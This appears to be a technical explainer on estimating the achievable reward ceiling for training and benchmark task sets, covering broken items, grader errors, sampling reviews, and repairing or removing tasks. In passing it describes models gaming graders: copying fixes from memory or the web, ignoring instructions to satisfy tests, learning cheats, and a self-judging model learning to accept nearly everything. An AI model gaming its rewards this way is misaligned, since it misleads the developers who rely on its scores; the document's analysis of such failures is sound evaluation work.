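Anthropic mentions tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that asked agents to optimise until they reached a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models lost reward by stopping at that score, and models that ignored the stated goal did better. Training on such tasks would reward a policy for disregarding its instructions. When the contradiction between instructions and grader is this simple, the policy's score could pass the assumed ceiling without any leaked answer.

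### What to do when a score exceeds the estimate

A score above the estimated ceiling means that the estimate is too low, that some successes are not correct work, or both. The developer should therefore check the estimate and the successes before revising the ceiling or the score. Raising the ceiling to match the score would have counted all of Opus 4.8's 87.1% as correct work. If the developer instead treats every pass on a supposedly broken item as cheating, a model that passed by reading the code carefully would be penalised.

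The place to start is the list of items that reviewers classed as broken and the model passed. For Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, that list contains at least 26 to 36 items, few enough for people to read every attempt. What they find determines which number to change:

| How the attempt passed | Estimated ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It inferred the requirement from the code | Raise cᵢ for the item | Keep the pass |
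| It guessed an unstated detail | Set cᵢ to the share of correct attempts that guess it | Keep the pass |
| It copied a repair from memory or from the web | No change | Leave the pass out |
| It ignored the instructions and matched the test | No change | Leave the pass out |

Reading the attempts will miss some lookups and memorised answers. Rerunning the items in a closed environment catches lookups more reliably, and newly written items of the same kind help reveal memorisation. If the policy does much worse on the new items, and reviewers judge them equally difficult, memorisation probably accounts for part of the original score.

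Scores below the ceiling need some of the same scrutiny. Epoch lists GPT-5.2 at 74% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 10 points under the implied ceiling, so the model's average would not have revealed its 31 surprising successes. OpenAI found them only by comparing the model's results with a list of specific items.

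## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Estimating the reward ceiling takes several checks. A developer can start with those that need the fewest resources, then run the more demanding ones on only a sample of the items still unresolved. For example, a policy's average reward might have levelled off at 0.78 on 1,000 equally weighted items with rewards of 0 or 1.

### The procedure

1. Run the reference solution and an empty submission on every item, and repair what fails. Suppose that afterwards every reference earns 1 and every empty submission earns 0.
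2. Have a stronger model attempt every item 64 times under the training limits. It solves 850 items at least once.
3. Draw 100 of those 850 items at random and inspect one success on each. Four prove invalid, and the model's other successes on those four items are no better.
4. Draw 60 of the 150 unsolved items at random and have people review them. They find 36 broken.

Models can make the 64,000 attempts unattended, but human review is slower. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 engineers needed two hours per item. At that rate, 60 reviews would take 120 hours, and reviewing the whole set would take 2,000.

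Logs and control runs can sort the unsolved items before anyone reads them. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* did this for 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. The first condition that a task met decided its label:

| Condition, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference | 14 |
| Infrastructure causes at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
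| Firm evidence shows that an agent can defeat the grader | Passable only by a bypass | 4 |
| The reference has run and always passed | Credible unsolved task | 78 |
| None of these | Undecided | 21 |

Two tasks that both score zero can have very different logs. On one, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before any real work began. On the other, 33 attempts failed after a median of about 275,000 output tokens, and the reference passed.

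This sorting does not replace human review. Of the 78 credible tasks, 53 have only one recorded run of the reference, and tests can be unfair even when the reference passes them. A panel of judging models agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 contested attempts.

### Upper and lower bounds

Valid successes set a lower bound on the ceiling, and confirmed faults set an upper bound. If 96% of the 850 solved items have a valid success, about 816 items are solvable. The ceiling is at least about 0.816 if the graders of those items accept all correct work. The reviewers confirmed 36 broken items. If correct work never passes on them, the ceiling is at most 0.964.

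The other 148 items remain undecided. Reviewers judged 24 of them sound, but no model has solved those. Nobody has reviewed another 90, and about 34 have only invalid successes.

A pooled success count is a lower bound on a task set's ceiling, because a better model might solve more tasks, but it is easy to mistake for an upper bound. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that variants of a small coding agent solved 107 of 263 tasks (41%) at least once, about twice the baseline's success rate per run. The paper correctly describes 41% as a limit on what any choice among its variants could reach on these tasks, but that limit does not apply to other models.

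### The point estimate

Start with the 150 unsolved items. Reviewers found 60% of their sample broken, which implies about 90 broken items, with a 95% Wilson interval of 71 to 107. If correct work never passes on those items and always passes on the rest, the ceiling is 0.91. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the sample covers 40% of the group. Allowing for that narrows it to about 75 to 104.)

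The invalid successes lower this estimate. They suggest that 4% of the 850 solved items, or 34, belong with the unsolved ones. Let u be the share of the set that the stronger model never solved, s the share it solved, f the fraction of solved items whose successes are invalid, and b the broken fraction among reviewed items. If b also applies to the items with invalid successes, the ceiling is

C ≈ 1 − b × (u + f × s) = 1 − 0.6 × (0.15 + 0.04 × 0.85) ≈ 0.89

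With n_b items reviewed and n_f successes inspected, the standard error is

√((u + f × s)² × b(1 − b) / n_b + (b × s)² × f(1 − f) / n_f) ≈ 0.015

This gives a range of roughly 0.86 to 0.92. The inspection of successes contributes over 40% of the variance, so inspecting another 100 successes would narrow the range almost as much as reviewing another 60 unsolved items, and would probably take less work.

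The range covers only sampling error, and three assumptions could shift the estimate:

- Items with invalid successes may be broken more or less often than unsolved ones. If none were broken, the ceiling would be 0.91, and if all were, 0.876.
- Correct work may sometimes pass on broken items. The effect is probably small here. If the model's attempts were otherwise right, a test that accepted even 10% of correct solutions would almost certainly have let one through in 64 attempts.
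- Some solved items may have overly strict tests. If correct work passes 97% of the time on the 816 solvable items, the ceiling falls by another 0.024. A developer can measure this by submitting varied correct solutions to a sample of solved items.

### Where the missing reward goes

The policy misses 0.22 of the possible reward. Suppose that all its passes are valid and fall on items that the stronger model also solves validly. The missing reward then has three sources:

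| Items on which the policy earns nothing | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Broken | 0.110 |
| Sound, but the stronger model has no valid success | 0.074 |
| Sound, and the stronger model succeeds | 0.036 |

Broken items therefore account for about half of the gap. Another 0.036 is achievable, because the stronger model solved the items involved. The reviewers judged the remaining 0.074 to be achievable too, but nobody has solved those items.

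The policy may have learned the stronger model's shortcuts. If it uses them to pass all 34 items with invalid successes, its reward from correct work is only 0.746, and 0.144 remains to be learned instead of 0.11. The developer should also inspect a sample of the policy's own successes.

### Repairing the items and rerunning the policy

An experiment can test whether the suspected faults lower the policy's reward. The developer repairs the items, reruns the same saved version of the policy on them, and compares the change in reward with a prediction made beforehand.

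When the tests are at fault, the developer can regrade saved attempts to predict the policy's success rate on the repaired items. Suppose the developer disables the unfair checks on the 36 confirmed broken items, and half of the policy's old attempts now pass. A rerun on the repaired items should then succeed about half the time, adding 18 expected passes and raising the overall average from 0.780 to 0.798.

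Such a small rise could be luck. With one attempt per item, the average has a random error of up to 0.013, and the difference between two runs has an error of up to 0.019. But on the repaired items alone, a rise from 0 to 0.5 would be clear. The developer should also rerun some unsolved items that were not repaired. If their success rate rises too, something other than the repairs is responsible. Zhang and colleagues included such a group when they added missing requirements to SWE-Gym tasks, and only the changed tasks improved.

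If the repaired items still score zero, the policy may be unable to solve them. The developer can then try the stronger model. If that model also fails, the diagnosis or the repair may be wrong, or the items may have been both broken and hard.

Missing information alone can make a solvable item impossible. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built 15 tasks that depended on private conventions, such as using 235 instead of 240 as the denominator of a baseline. Given the same instructions in every attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of attempts when it also had a short document stating the conventions, and none without it. On one task, the researchers supplied a plausible but incorrect document, and the model failed all five attempts, which suggests that the improvement came from the correct information rather than the extra text. The researchers planted these gaps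 on purpose, so repairing an ordinary faulty item may have a much smaller effect.

If the roughly 110 broken items were repaired and the policy then succeeded on half of its attempts at them, its average would rise to about 0.835. But the ceiling would rise to 1, so the policy would have more left to learn than before.

### Why deleting items proves nothing

Deleting the suspected items also raises the average, by arithmetic alone. If the developer removes 90 items on which the policy always earns zero, its average becomes

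780 / 910 ≈ 0.86

Removing all 150 unsolved items would give 780 / 850, or about 0.92. The policy solves the same 780 items in each case.

Training rewards can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, with three runs per set, and tested it on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

| Training set | Average training reward | Gain on the outside tests |
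|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 52.1% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 60.6% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 57.8% | 3.9 points |

Replacing the never-solved tasks gave the highest training reward but the smallest gain. One bad run is much of the reason the gain was so small. Without that run, the gain would be 2.3 points, so the order of the first two rows is uncertain. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more certain, because it stays at least 1.6 points whichever run is left out.

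Training reward was 5.7 points higher on the audited set than on the original one. It was only 2 points higher on the 314 tasks that the two sets share, so most of the extra reward came from having different tasks.

### Repairing, removing or keeping unsolved items

Removing all 150 unsolved tasks would discard about 60 sound ones. Developers pay roughly $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain, so replacing those 60 would cost $12,000 to $120,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so keeping the 90 broken ones would cost about $216,000.

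Removal looks better on these figures, but they leave out what the policy could learn from the sound items. Hard items often become learnable during training, which is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted some tasks with an initial success rate of zero. Reflection AI's Beam reliably solved only about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end.

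Training on broken items can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In one SWE-Gym task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the tests required a second programming interface that the instructions never mention. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what the instructions asked and received no reward. The only rewarded attempt went beyond the instructions.

Such cases are rare among never-solved tasks, because the model learns nothing from a task until some attempt earns a reward. In the runs on the original tasks, never-solved tasks with unfair tests made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts but only 0.9% of the groups with a learning signal. Tasks with unfair tests that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with a learning signal. Deleting never-solved tasks therefore saves compute but leaves most of the misleading signal in place.

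Other kinds of fault may do more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) argues that grader errors with a consistent pattern can lower the plateau or make training collapse, whereas earlier work had suggested that errors only slow training down. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of the paper, false negatives mainly cause delay, while false positives can stall or collapse training. A broken item that rejects all correct work therefore mostly wastes attempts, and one that also rewards a shortcut is a better candidate for immediate removal.

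Repair keeps the sound part of an item, but it often fails. Zhang and colleagues removed 471 faulty tasks because no change to the instructions could fix them. Both of their AI models reached that judgement on 310 of these, and nearly all the others had tests tied to internal details of the code, such as a private name. The team tried to repair another 588 and accepted 184 of the repairs, so they saved only about one faulty task in six. They followed strict rules, leaving the tests alone with one exception and rejecting any new instruction that leaked the solution. A developer willing to rewrite tests could probably save more.

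*WorkRover* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, reports that its automated method for repairing environments fixed 70.3% of defects without causing new failures in related tasks, compared with 60.7% for regenerating the whole environment.

Automatic removal can also discard far too many tasks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a rule that removed a task if a detector flagged any of its 16 attempts as cheating. By step 55, the rule had removed 98% of the 256 code repositories in the pool. In the runs that repaired graders instead, the detector wrongly flagged 448 of 29,709 valid passes, or 1.5%. At that rate, a sound task with 16 valid passes has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm each time it comes up. The best repair method kept all 256 repositories.

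More attempts can help a developer decide what to do with unreviewed items. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 further attempts with a larger budget on their never-solved tasks. Among the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% had unfair tests that the researchers could not fix by changing the instructions, compared with 34% of those that the model solved at least once in these attempts. In the example, the developer could repair or remove the 36 confirmed broken items, keep the 24 that reviewers judged sound, and run more attempts on the remaining 90 before deciding what to do with them.

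### What training teams discard

Published discard rates are high, but most combine faulty items with items of the wrong difficulty. Reflection AI began with several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million after filtering for quality and difficulty. It reports a rate for quality alone for synthetic tasks in professional work, such as writing reports and spreadsheets. After a first round of checks, a model from a different family voted three times on whether each remaining task had any of five kinds of defect, and about 42% of those tasks passed.

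*LEGO-RL* (2026) screened its coding tasks mainly for difficulty. In the unscreened pool, the model Qwen3.6-27B never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. The final training set contains the 2,699 tasks that the model solved one to three times in four attempts. Four attempts are too few to show that the unsolved tasks are broken, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all four 41% of the time.

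Reflection AI looked more closely at the failures. Besides having judging models diagnose the groups of software attempts in which none had succeeded, it looked for submission failures and for nearly identical repairs that had received different grades. For science questions that it adapted from online forums, a similar review compared several attempts with the reference answer:

| Pattern in the attempts | Diagnosis |
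|---|---|
| Several agree on an answer that differs from the reference | Wrong reference |
| A rejected answer is right under another reading of the question | Ambiguous question |
| Equivalent answers receive different grades | Unreliable judge |
| None of these | Real difficulty |

The first pattern is a strong hint but not proof, because attempts by one model can share a mistake.

After every round of experiments, Reflection AI reviewed attempts again to see whether faulty tasks explained the successes and failures. It removed tasks when the policy found a new way to cheat on them. In professional work, it left such tasks out of later mixtures until it had repaired and rechecked them. The pool shrank over time, so a ceiling estimated for an early version would not have applied to a later one.

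There is some evidence that filtering helps. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* compared its model with one trained on 3,500 environments drawn at random from an unfiltered collection, and the model trained on unfiltered data scored clearly lower on average. The two training sets may have differed in difficulty as well as quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broken items.

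Developers also discard items that the policy has mastered, and this is easier to check. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retired coding tasks once every attempt in a group succeeded. It later retested 900 of them, and the average reward on each of the three collections was between 0.946 and 0.968. A reconstructed average over a full set should therefore count retired items at about 0.95 rather than 1. If 300 of the 1,000 items in the example had been retired, this would lower the average by 0.015.

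### Partial credit and judging models

Many tasks have no simple pass or fail. For example, a model may score a business report against a list of criteria, and the ceiling then depends on how often the model gives good work a high score.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn each prompt into a checklist, and the reward is the share of criteria that a judging model accepts. Let t be the probability that the judge accepts a criterion that the response meets, and v the probability that it rejects one that the response misses. The expected judgement on a criterion is

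(1 − v) + (t + v − 1) × Y

where Y is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. For a perfect response, every Y is 1 and the expression reduces to t. So cᵢ equals t however long the checklist is.

The same judgements give very different ceilings under other rules. Tian and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies the verdicts on all K criteria, so a single rejection makes it zero. If the judge's errors are independent, cᵢ is t^K. For professional work, Reflection AI adds up the weighted verdicts and gives a reward of 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The table assumes ten equally weighted criteria, independent errors and t = 0.97. The last column also assumes that correct work can't meet one criterion, perhaps because it asks for a figure missing from the source documents, and that the judge always rejects the work on that criterion.

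| Reward rule | cᵢ if all ten criteria are reachable | cᵢ if one is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria accepted | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1 only if the judge accepts all ten | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 if the judge accepts at least eight | 0.997 | 0.97 |

The threshold rule gives the highest ceiling because a response can still earn full reward after a few wrong rejections. It also gives full reward to work that misses two criteria. If the judge's errors tend to occur together, the all-ten rule has a higher ceiling than the table shows. With a judge that wrongly rejects either every criterion or none, that ceiling would be 0.97.

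To estimate t, a developer can collect responses that experts have confirmed as correct and have the judge score each one several times. If the scores for the same response differ, the judge is unstable. If the judge marks a criterion as unmet every time, the criterion may be unreachable, and someone should compare it with the instructions.

The choice of scoring rule changes the plateau as well as the ceiling. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), coding agents build whole software repositories, and hidden tests check the result. Of 121 submissions that fell short of a full pass, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. An all-or-nothing rule scores those 95 at zero, while a partial-credit rule would give each 0.9 or more. These near misses are a good place to look for unfair tests, especially if several strong models fail the same test.

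A partial-credit plateau can look close to the ceiling even when few responses are fully correct. The average reward can also rise because the judge becomes more lenient. Dash and colleagues trained a model that judged its own responses, without safeguards against this. Its reward rose because it had learned to accept nearly everything, but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following with rule-based grading, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. A ceiling estimate for such a run is useful only if the developer keeps the judge fixed.

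### When to estimate again

An estimate applies to one set of items under one grader and one set of limits. Most changes require only part of the procedure again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New grader or judge | Reference and empty runs, and grading of saved attempts |
| New time, token or memory limits | Reference runs and the stronger model's attempts |
| New task mixture | The weighted average, plus all checks on added items |
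| New, stronger model | Attempts at unsolved items, and inspection of the new successes |

Regrading saved attempts shows how much of a change in reward comes from the grader and how much from the policy. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 training tasks, and the average reward on those tasks was about 13 points lower than in runs without the new tests. When they applied the new tests to attempts from the earlier runs, the reward fell by about as much, so almost all of the drop came from the grader. In the two pairs of runs they could compare, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

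Changing the mixture can move the ceiling even if no item changes. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 items are mathematics with a ceiling of 0.97 and 400 are coding with a ceiling of 0.77, so the overall ceiling is 0.89. If the developer raises coding to 60% of the mixture, the overall ceiling drops to 0.85. Reflection AI changed the mixture several times during Beam's training, then introduced harder software tasks 83% of the way through, so no single ceiling could describe the whole run.

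Results from a new model narrow the range more often than they change the estimate. Suppose a new model validly solves 25 of the 150 unsolved items, including 10 of the 24 that reviewers had judged sound. Of the 125 items still unsolved, people have reviewed 50 and found 36 broken. That is 72%, which again implies 90 broken items, but the lower bound on the ceiling has risen from about 0.816 to 0.841. If the new model validly solves several of the 36 items that reviewers called broken, the reviewers were too strict and need to recheck the rest of the 36.
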